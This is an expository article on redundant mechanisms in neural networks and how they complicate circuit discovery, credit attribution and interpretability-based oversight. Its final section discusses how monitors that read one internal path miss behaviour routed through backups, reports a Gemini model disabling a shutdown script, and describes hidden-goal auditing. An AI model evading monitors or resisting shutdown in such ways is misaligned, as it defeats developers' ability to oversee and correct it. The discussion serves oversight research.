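Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the group on each question. In some cases, a single neuron was enough to flip the answer. The full group flipped the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it too. Someone who had found only one of these subsets might have thought it was the only mechanism.

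Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the link as exploratory. The margin also varies by question, so some other difference between the questions could explain the link.

Part of the link may be arithmetic. Suppose the neurons' effects add up and all push in the same direction. Then two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if the full group shifts the margin by more than twice its original size, which a given shift is more likely to do when the margin is small. In the experiment, the median shift was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the margin. The effects were roughly additive, but neurons together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which makes disjoint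 subsets somewhat easier to find.

In the OR network, B makes up for the loss of A. The neurons Yavuz studied rarely interacted in this way, so two disjoint subsets may be parts of one combined effect that is larger than needed to move the model away from "Scar". The test also doesn't identify what produced "Scar" originally, only what is enough to move the model away from it. Patching in activations from a different two-step question reduced the margin by about 85 to 92 per cent, so some of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

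Finding no disjoint subset is weaker evidence than finding one. Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 chosen neurons but no neurons outside them, so alternatives might exist among the rest. Disjoint subsets passed the margin-based test, but Yavuz did not check what text the model wrote when each was patched. Yavuz did check the text for four subsets of Qwen3-1.7B neurons on the *Lion King* question, and all four included the same two neurons.

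### Many circuits, one mechanism

Circuits that pass the same tests may be separate mechanisms or different samples of the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for the second view. They gave models sequences made up of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target by copying it from its earlier position. The words in each sequence came from a single frequency band, so some sequences contained only common words and others only rarer ones, but the task was always the same.

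One study used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It ran the search on each model for four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them, with three sets of sequences for each, producing 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band overlapped by only 38.5 per cent on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation came from repeating the search, although the bands had at first appeared to have different circuits.

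To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges unique to one condition's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose, both in that condition and in the others. If those edges performed a special computation for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words.

| Model | Gain in the same condition | Gain in other conditions | Gain from random edges |
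|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.010 |

The edges helped almost as much in the other conditions. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 per cent of the accuracy that was missing with only the edges common to all five. A smaller set of experiments on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

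To check that their procedure could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determined which rule applied. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required ignoring the prompt and using a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, while removing MLPs did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21 per cent, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect when different inputs call for different mechanisms.

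This control does not rule out two mechanisms that both operate on every input. In the OR network, one search might select A and another B, and each circuit would work perfectly on every test set. A transfer test would find no difference between them, although A and B are separate nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results cannot distinguish real redundancy from many small subgraphs of one mechanism, and that they would have to ablate several circuits together to do so. They have shown that word frequency does not determine which mechanism the model uses, which is a narrower claim than their title, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

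Their interchange experiments have the same limitation. They replaced the entire residual stream at the final position with that from a prompt in another frequency band, and in the four larger models the output followed the substituted prompt at least 94 per cent of the time. But this worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. Two different mechanisms would both pass this test if they stored their answers in the same format.

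### The view that no circuit is canonical

Chen and colleagues conclude, more radically, that explanations of this type are inherently non-canonical, so every circuit is one valid realisation among many and none deserves to be called the mechanism. Their position is still close to that of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. Both groups treat a discovered circuit as one member of an equivalence class, and neither would accept a single search as proof of how the model works. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues count sets of edges, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count computations.

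Removing one circuit and checking whether another still works would best distinguish between the views. In the closest result to this, the rest of GPT-2 failed after A was removed, even though it included most of B. This suggests one dense computation that many sparse subsets can imitate, rather than several mechanisms that can each run alone. Chen and colleagues also describe the model's computation as dense and distributed, so their results fit this interpretation better than one in which separate circuits coexist.

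Circuits look more alike when compared at a coarser level, but this can be misleading. A and B share few edges but have 64 per cent of their components in common. But each circuit uses about 70 per cent of all components, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54 per cent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing circuits across tasks. Circuits made of whole components were highly consistent, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks but far less consistent. A circuit may be consistent only because it includes general-purpose parts that almost every task requires.

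Bayat Makou and colleagues show that the level of detail also affects tests of faithfulness. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. An incomplete circuit can therefore seem complete, and two circuits with different connections can seem interchangeable because both tests restored the same missing ones.

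### Describing the network at a coarser level

Causal abstraction is a more principled way to ignore irrelevant differences. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a few variables, along with an alignment map that specifies how the network's activations correspond to those variables. To test the proposal, the researcher replaces some activations with those from another input. If the map is right, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output does when the researcher makes the same change to the corresponding variable.

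In the OR network, the researcher could treat A and B as one variable that is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Replacing both activations at once then changes this variable and the output together. It no longer matters whether a circuit contains A, B or both, or whether B is inactive until A fails, because this coarser description doesn't distinguish between the two nodes. It is enough for finding where the network holds X, but not for predicting what will happen if A breaks.

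The ambiguity can also return at the coarser level, where Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can pass the test in the same network. Sun and Toneva therefore treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network carries it out.

How serious this is depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. For example, suppose the algorithm for indirect object identification has a variable for whether the first name is the repeated one. An unrestricted map could assign "yes" to every activation that leads the network to output the second name, and "no" to every activation that leads to the first. Changing "yes" to "no" would then change the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts, even if the network never computes which name repeats. Because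 the map sorts activations by the output they lead to, passing the test is little evidence of how the network produces that output.

Researchers can prevent such trivial fits by allowing only simple maps, such as the straight directions that distributed alignment search looks for. But this restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, just as the earlier example assumes that rain does not affect demand. If the network stores a variable in a different way, the search may miss it. Causal abstraction therefore lets researchers choose which differences to ignore, but it does not make explanations unique without further assumptions about the map.

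### Comparing mechanisms across models

Sun and Toneva instead test whether two models share an algorithm, without trying to identify it. They applied their method to their hand-written networks and to GPT-2 and Pythia models performing indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share a different one. On the scale where 1 means indistinguishable, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two.

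If Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B solve the task in the same way, as the method indicates, researchers could study the smaller model and apply what they learn to the larger one. They would still have to choose among the circuits that fit the smaller model, but they would not have to start again for each model size.

The comparison of model families is weaker evidence than the tests on hand-written networks. The method measures how easily a linear transformation can turn one model's internal representations into another's. Models from the same family might have similar representations because they share an architecture and training data, even if they use different algorithms for this task. To tell whether the similarity comes from a shared algorithm, researchers would need models from one family that solve the task differently, or models from different families that solve it in the same way.

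## Reporting a split, a range or a group

If mechanisms A and B can each produce the output, a researcher needs a rule to split the credit between them, and different rules give different splits. It is often safer to credit the pair as a whole or to report the range of shares that the evidence allows.

### Splitting the credit between two copies

Take the network in which A and B both copy X and the output is A OR B. Let X be 1, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the nodes in $S$ remain and the others are set to zero. Then

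$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1$$

Suppose we start with both nodes ablated and restore them one at a time. A gets a credit of 1 if we restore it first, because the output rises from 0 to 1, and 0 if we restore it last, because the output is already 1. A's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 1/2. If $k$ nodes all copy X, only the first one restored gets credit. Each node is first in $1/k$ of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$. A's value therefore falls with every extra copy, as the conditional values of copied input features do.

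The variant in which B is inactive unless A is missing has the same four values, because ablating A switches B on. Any score that depends only on these values therefore gives the same credits in both networks, even though A supplies the whole output of the intact run in the variant. To tell the networks apart, the researcher needs another measurement, either B's activation in the intact run or the output when A is ablated and B is held at its intact value.

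### Rules for assigning credit

Adding a third node, C, that also copies X makes the differences between rules easier to see. The output of this second network is C AND (A OR B), which requires C but only one of A and B. The table shows the results of applying five rules to both networks when X is 1.

| Rule | Question | A OR B | C AND (A OR B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How much does the output fall if we remove only this node? | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0, C 1 |
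| Shapley value | How much does the node add on average, over all orders? | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | How many other changes would make the output depend on this node? | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 1 |
| MinShap | What is the least the node adds in any context? | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0, C 0 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | Which sets are enough, with nothing to spare? | {A}, {B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |

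Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, computed Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. They ablated filters by fixing them at their average output and measured the network's accuracy. Exact values would require testing every subset of filters, so they sampled random orderings of the filters and used most of the computation on those close to the cut-off for the top 100. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

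The ranking thus finds indispensable filters, but it is less reliable for finding indispensable functions. If ten filters all perform the same function, worth 1, each gets 0.1 and ranks below a filter that alone performs a function worth 0.2. Removing the top-ranked filters would not expose this mistake.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The Shapley value of each vote is 1/11. The responsibilities add up to 11/6, so they can't be read as shares. They are more useful as a measure of fault tolerance. If three copies of a mechanism each have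 a responsibility of 1/3, the system still works after losing any two of them.

Unlike the other scores in the table, responsibility can take the wiring into account. Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. If the causal model contains only the two throws and the bottle, each throw has a responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hits, Suzy's responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. Similarly, in the silent backup, A's responsibility is 1 and B's is 0 once the model includes the rule by which A keeps B off. Suzy's responsibility of 1 depends on considering a case in which she does not throw and Billy misses, even though he never misses in the example. If we exclude such cases, her responsibility is 1/2 again.

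Reporting sufficient sets requires no numbers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) pairs them with blocking sets. A set of components is blocking if every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. In the three-node network, the minimal blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, so C is indispensable, and A and B can replace each other. The two kinds of set determine each other. A smallest faithful circuit is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set, and the same holds with faithful circuits and blocking sets swapped.

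The proof assumes that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, but this can fail. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, one node carries $x_2$, two others each carry $x_1$, and the output is the exclusive-or of all the nodes present. The node carrying $x_2$ is a faithful circuit by itself. Adding one copy of $x_1$ makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding the second makes it faithful again. Removing any single node from the full set of three changes the output, so a search that prunes one component at a time would stop there, even though both copies of $x_1$ could be removed together. Language models may also violate the assumption, since adding a negative name mover to a circuit can lower the logit of the correct name.

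Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, propose replacing the Shapley average with a minimum, so that a component scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one context. Both nodes in the OR network score zero, which correctly indicates that either one can be removed without losing the output. However, deleting every component that scores zero would remove both nodes, and the output would be lost.

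The result for C is worse, because its minimum is zero even though the network needs it. C adds nothing when A and B are both absent. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming what they call null monotonicity: a component that adds nothing in one context adds nothing in any larger one. They derive this from standard assumptions for their main problem, selecting input variables for prediction. They also suggest applying the method to attention heads and circuits, where the assumption is much harder to believe. In the circuit for indirect object identification, for example, the heads that find the repeated name may contribute nothing unless the later heads that use this information are present.

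### Why a Shapley value does not reveal redundancy

Suppose nodes A and B both copy X in three networks. The first outputs A OR B, the second A AND B, and the third the average of A and B. Each network outputs 1 when X is 1 and 0 when both nodes are ablated. Because the nodes play symmetric roles and their Shapley values add up to 1, each node gets 1/2. Removing A alone doesn't change the output of the OR network, but it lowers the output by 1 in the AND network and by 1/2 in the averaging network. A Shapley value of 1/2 is therefore not enough to tell whether A is dispensable.

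Zheng and Raskutti give an example with input features. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise with variance 1, and let $X_3$ be $X_2$ plus more noise of the same kind. The outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two features add no information about the outcome. But the Shapley values, which divide up the explained variance of 3, are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. $X_1$ and $X_2$ get credit for the orders in which they come before $X_3$.

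The same thing happens with whole models. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) considers a platform operator who runs many models and wants to retire the superfluous ones. It shows that a model can have a positive Shapley value even when it behaves exactly like a fixed mixture of the others, so that the operator could replace it by routing its queries to them. The paper argues that Shapley values are for sharing a reward fairly among contributors, not for finding contributors that a system can spare.

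This is a defect in the Shapley value only if someone uses the value to decide what to delete. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about correlated features, where methods divide the credit differently because they estimate different quantities. The paper's own score measures what a feature adds beyond a chosen set of closely related features, and it is zero for an exact duplicate. The score did best on data with planted near-duplicates, and its results on real data were mixed.

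Researchers have not agreed on how to measure redundancy in information theory. The usual approach, partial information decomposition, divides the information several sources carry about a target into parts that are shared, unique to one source, or available only from a combination. The measurable quantities do not determine these parts. For three sources there are eighteen parts and only seven equations, as Gutknecht (2026) notes in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*. Extra principles could determine the parts, but Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that three natural ones conflict: no part is negative, information about a compound target adds up in steps, and relabelling the values changes nothing. If no part is negative, two identical sources share all their information about the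 target, but proposed measures disagree about sources that overlap only partly.

### Crediting the group

The total for A and B is the same under all of these choices. Removing both nodes lowers the output from 1 to 0 in either version of the OR network, so the pair's contribution is 1. As with two identical regressors, the evidence identifies the total but not how to split it between A and B.

Gong and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small show how much a split can vary. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when we remove each group of heads before the other and after it, along with the average of the two.

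| | Removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| All 11 heads | | | 1.30 |

The credit for the name movers more than triples if we remove the backups first. The averages make the two groups look almost equally important, although in the intact run the name movers' direct effect is more than four times that of the backups. A report can avoid choosing an order by giving 1.30 for the eleven heads together, along with the direct effects in the intact run.

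Adding up separate effects can also overstate a group's contribution. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Many correspond to a known biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov set features to zero, singly and in combination, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

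Removing two features from the same process together had an effect 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features the ratio was 0.59. If removing each feature alone has an effect of 1, removing two together has an effect of about 1.5, and removing three about 1.8. Across eight groups of three, 94.1 per cent of the 5,000 effects that Kendiukhov examined were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven were larger.

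Kendiukhov takes ratios below 1 as evidence that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information, but backups produce ratios above 1. In both the OR network and GPT-2 small, removing the redundant components together does more damage than the total from removing them separately. Ratios below 1 are typical of an AND gate, where losing either input does all the damage. They can also arise from saturation, because once one removal has reduced a later feature to zero, a second removal cannot reduce it further. The features may still carry overlapping information, but the results suggest that they rarely act as backups for one another. The one group that mixed two processes had a ratio of 0.56, so the pattern may not be specific to related features.

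In both models, the joint effect is the right figure for the group, and it has to be measured by ablating the group's nodes together. It still depends on which nodes the researcher includes in the group. If a third node also copies X, ablating A and B together has no effect, so the pair's attribution is zero.

### Reporting a range

Sometimes a researcher has chosen a quantity but has not made all the measurements it requires. Economists call a quantity partially identified if the evidence is compatible with several values of it but not with every value. They report all the compatible values, called the identified set, instead of adding assumptions until only one value is left. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, a review of this work, describes researchers who start with assumptions they find plausible and ask what they can learn from the data, rather than starting with the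 goal of an exact value.

Charles Manski, the economist most associated with this approach, justifies it with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, he complains that economists have relied on untenable assumptions to get exact answers about the effects of policies.

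Suppose a researcher wants the Shapley value of A in a network whose output is 1 when intact and 0 when both A and B are ablated. Let $a$ be the output when only A remains and $b$ the output when only B remains. Then

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a + (1 - b)\big]$$

The researcher knows that the output always lies between 0 and 1 but has not yet measured $a$ or $b$. The table shows how the possible values of $\phi_A$ narrow. The numbers are invented.

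| What the researcher knows or assumes | Range for $\phi_A$ |
|---|---|
| The output lies between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Also, removing A leaves an output of 0.9 ($b = 0.9$) | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Also assumes that A adds at least as much alone as it adds to B | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| Assumes instead that A and B do at least as well together as the sum of what each does alone | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| No such assumption, but also measures that removing B leaves 0.8 ($a = 0.8$) | 0.45 |

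A single ablation halves the range, and a second reduces it to one value. A measurement can only remove candidates, so it never widens the range. Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games*, prove a version of this for games in which some groups' earnings are unknown. They add up the highest Shapley value each player could still have and subtract the total to be shared. This gap never grows as more earnings become known, and they study which groups to measure next to close it quickly.

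Their bounds rely on the assumption in the fourth row, which economists call superadditivity. It is reasonable for companies that can always choose to work separately. Redundant components violate it, because A and B each do nearly the whole job alone, so together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the assumption gives the narrowest range of any row before the last measurement, but that range excludes the true value of 0.45. The assumption in the third row suits redundancy better, but it barely narrows the range. It would also be wrong for two components that work only in combination.

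Filling in missing measurements with a default value assumes even more. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) reports that many applications ignore unknown values or replace them with zero, and describes this as hardly satisfactory. Here, setting $a$ to zero would give A a credit of 0.05, the bottom of the range, and the report would not show that the researcher had never run the network with A alone.

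### Separating the range from sampling error

In practice, the output of 0.9 would be an average over a sample of prompts. If its margin of error were 0.02 either way, the range of 0.05 to 0.55 would widen to 0.04 to 0.56. A hundred times as many prompts would shrink the margin to 0.002 and the range to 0.049 to 0.551. More prompts could never narrow the range beyond 0.05 to 0.55, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from never having ablated B. A report that gives only the margin of error makes the result look far more certain than it is.

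The figures of 0.28 and 1.00 for the name movers are a different case. Gong and colleagues made every measurement needed to compute them, and both are correct. They differ because they measure different things, so more prompts or ablations won't make them agree.

### Reporting a class of circuits

The same distinction applies to circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They used EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, as attribution patching does, but averages the gradients over several steps between an original prompt and a corrupted one. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt.

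For each model and task, 100 new data sets were made by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and a circuit search was run on each. On average, two of these circuits shared 56 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. The overlap was 79 per cent with new prompts of the same kind and 80 per cent with paraphrased prompts.

Changing the search settings mattered more. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so they were equally good by this measure. But the circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and the smallest shared only three edges with the largest. For indirect object identification, the seven circuits also varied in size, from 3 to 12 edges, but they all disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their differences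 are not evidence of several good explanations.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability partly to the edges themselves. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. They conclude that the effect is not a fixed property of the edge. The average effect over prompts is fixed, however, and is not especially hard to estimate, since with 100 independent prompts its standard error would be about 5 per cent of the mean. The gradient estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Much of the instability probably comes from the final step, in which the search keeps or discards each edge, because a tiny change in score can reverse that decision for edges close to the cut-off.

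They recommend that researchers publish the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled data sets, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability does not prove non-identification, because better estimates might remove it. Stability does not prove identification either, because a search that always picks the earlier of two equivalent nodes will return the same circuit every time, with an overlap of 1, without showing that the other node would have worked equally well.

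A report on a circuit therefore needs to include both the variation between repeated searches and the class of circuits that pass the test. The table gives an example for the three-node network, with invented results for the repeated searches.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test that a circuit must pass | Same output as the full network for X = 0 and X = 1, with other nodes set to zero |
| How many candidates the researcher tested | All 8 subsets |
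| Circuits that pass | {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, B, C} |
| Common to all of them | C |
| Required alternatives | At least one of A and B |
| Results of 100 repeated searches | {A, C} 60 times, {B, C} 40 times |
| Average overlap between searches | 0.68 |

Listing only the common part would omit the fact that the network needs A or B, so the blocking set {A, B} should have its own line. The overlap of 0.68 is below the suggested minimum, even though every search was right about C and right that one of the other nodes is enough. Because A and B are interchangeable here, the 60 and 40 reflect only how the search breaks ties, not shares of credit. This is a problem for Méloux and colleagues' proposal that researchers report a probability distribution over circuits, with repeated searches as a first approximation.

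Nobody can list every passing circuit in a large network, but it may be possible to bound some of their properties. Hadad and colleagues bound the size of the smallest faithful circuit. The size of any faithful circuit they find is an upper limit. For a lower limit, they collect small blocking sets and compute the smallest group of components that includes at least one from each set, since no faithful circuit can be smaller than that. In some runs on image classifiers the two limits were equal, which proves that the circuit they found was as small as possible. This method again requires that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they chose a test of faithfulness for which they could prove this.

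Which circuits belong to the class also depends on the inputs tested. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons by checking sampled images. Only 19 per cent of these remained faithful under every small alteration of the images. When the researchers required proof of faithfulness under all such alterations, the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and all of them passed, but each search took about ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Current proof methods cannot handle large language models.

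### When a range is too wide

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision it is used for. In the example with two nodes, a range of 0.05 to 0.55 for A's share of the credit rules out a claim that A deserves, say, 0.6 or more. It does not show whether A or B deserves more, because A's share could be above or below 0.5.

Bounds without assumptions are often too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses Manski's worst-case bounds on the average effect of a treatment, where each person's outcome under the treatment they did not receive is unknown. If the outcome is 0 or 1, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1 without data. The data reduce the width of this range from 2 to 1, but the narrower range often includes zero, so the researcher cannot tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

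Classes of circuits can also be too wide. The 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for indirect object identification shared only 11 edges, so someone who wants to change how GPT-2 handles names learns little from them about where to intervene. That person could look for an experiment that rules out some of the circuits, or make a claim about a larger group of components instead. They could also assume, for example, that the model uses the smallest circuit, but then the conclusion is only as credible as the assumption.

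The decision may not require the quantity with the wide range, so that is also worth checking. An engineer who wants to delete A to save computation does not need its Shapley value, because the first ablation already showed that the output stays at 0.9 without A. The engineer can decide whether that is good enough.

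## Judging an oversight claim that rests on an attribution

Some developers and auditors now cite evidence about a model's internals when they decide whether to release it and what to watch for while it runs. Anthropic, for example, experimented with several interpretability methods when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for release in February 2026. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks of relying on such methods. Redundant mechanisms add more to that risk for some types of claim than for others.

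| Type of claim | What it needs | How redundancy can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: "this signal precedes the behaviour" | A stable association wherever the monitor will run | The behaviour also arises by a path without the signal |
| Control: "removing this stops the behaviour" | Removal tests in which backups can respond | Another path takes over |
| Reasons: "it acted because of A, not B" | An identified share for each, or credit to the group | Either would have been enough |
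| Absence: "no such mechanism exists" | Evidence about every alternative in a stated class | Each candidate looks idle because another covers for it |

### A monitor that reads one path

In an invented example, a model sometimes deletes files that its user wanted to keep, and researchers have collected 1,000 runs in which this happens. The deletion comes through path A in 900 of them, and only path B is active in the other 100. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever A is active catches 900 deletions and misses 100.

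The test set determines whether anyone notices the misses. If the researchers built it from prompts known to trigger deletions through A, the monitor scores 100 per cent, however many of these prompts they use. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 runs would almost certainly expose the problem, since the chance of drawing no B-only run is about 0.5 per cent. The researchers therefore need to select test runs by the model's behaviour rather than its activations.

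Even a random sample measures only the present mix of prompts. If the model later receives prompts for which half the deletions go through B, a monitor that reads only A will miss that half. Researchers can look for such deletions in advance by ablating A and checking whether deletions continue. Any that do can be used to test the monitor, although a path that works after an ablation may be rare in normal use.

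Redundancy is harmless to the monitor if A and B are both active in every run. The monitor would then catch every deletion by reading A, even if removing A would not prevent any of them, because a signal can predict a behaviour without being necessary for it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for example by preferring simple ones, when ambiguity arises because many predictive models fit the same data. When it arises because several mechanisms are each sufficient, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. Restricting the explanations would not help here, because the simplest detector that fits an A-only test set reads only A.

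### Blocking one path

Suppose the developer now blocks A instead of watching it. In 600 of the 900 runs that use A, B takes over when A fails, and in the other 300 it does not. In the 100 B-only runs, nothing takes over from B.

| Paths blocked | Deletions that still happen | Deletions caught by the monitor that reads A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 |
| A | 700 | 0 |
| B | 900 | 900 |
| A and B | 0 | None to catch |

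A is active in 90 per cent of the deletions, but blocking it prevents only 30 per cent of them. Once A is blocked, the monitor also misses all 700 remaining deletions.

To test a control claim, the experimenter has to let the rest of the network react. If the experimenter held B at its intact value during the test, blocking A would seem to prevent 900 deletions, three times the real number.

A developer does not always need a list of backups. If blocking A ends the behaviour on a representative sample of prompts, with every other component free to respond, then no backup restored it on those prompts. If the behaviour continues, the developer needs the list to know what else to block. Conditional co-ablation is one method for finding backups. Such a list can be far from complete, as it was for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

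### Saying why a model acted

Of the 1,000 deletions, 900 happened because of A if we count the runs in which A supplied the behaviour, but only 300 if we count those that would not have happened without it. A's Shapley value, summed over the runs, is 600, because the two paths split the credit in runs where either would have been enough. A developer who is told only that A was responsible for 60 per cent of deletions can't tell from this that a monitor on A would catch 900 of them and that blocking A would prevent 300.

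"Because of A, not B" is true of 300 runs under all three rules and false of the 100 B-only runs. In the remaining 600, A was the active path and B was an available backup. If the researchers have not tested which path was active, they can still say that these deletions needed at least one of the two.

Researchers can sometimes test a claim about a model's reasons by changing the prompt. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warning it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This might have been self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown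 took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

If a wish to avoid shutdown had been enough by itself to cause the resistance, some resistance should have remained after the new instruction resolved the conflict. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong wish to avoid shutdown. It is weaker evidence against a mild one, because the instruction also gave a firmer order to accept shutdown. Cancelling the remaining problems would have removed the conflict without adding that order.

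In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant and explain which attributes in its model contributed. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work at Discover Financial Services, warn that spreading attribution over many dependent features can push all of them down the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three nearly identical measures of debt contribute 0.1 each to a refusal and a short credit history contributes 0.2. A notice listing only the top-ranked feature would cite the credit history, although debt contributed 0.3. Treating the debt measures as one feature corrects this. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that conditional and interventional values for whole groups are equal if the groups are independent of one another. The reasons are then nearly the same for models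 that make nearly the same decisions. Grouping the measures, however, does not show the applicant which measure of debt mattered.

### Claiming that no such mechanism exists

In the invented example, none of the 1,000 deletions happens once both paths are blocked, which is evidence against a third path. If a third path would take over in a proportion $p$ of such runs, the chance of seeing no deletions in 1,000 independent runs is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is below 5 per cent when $p$ is more than about 0.3 per cent. In general, finding nothing in $n$ independent runs puts the rate below roughly $3/n$ at the same 5 per cent level. This limit applies only to the kind of runs sampled, so a third path could still take over often on other kinds of prompt.

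Ablating components one at a time, or even in pairs, gives much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent, because it would miss one with three copies. Anyone making the claim therefore has to say which sets of components and which prompts it covers, for example "no single head and no pair of heads, on prompts of this kind".

A search should also be tested to see whether it would have found its target. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. If teams usually find planted goals, their failure to find one in another model is some evidence that the model has none. Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, particularly if they run through a single path, so it would be worth planting some with backup paths.

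### Whether uniqueness matters

A developer can block both paths without deciding whether they form one mechanism or two. This suggests that oversight may not need unique explanations, though researchers disagree about how broadly this applies.

Nanda and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a goal they cannot test directly, such as catching a future model that schemes against its developers. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. This criterion does not require checking whether other explanations fit equally well.

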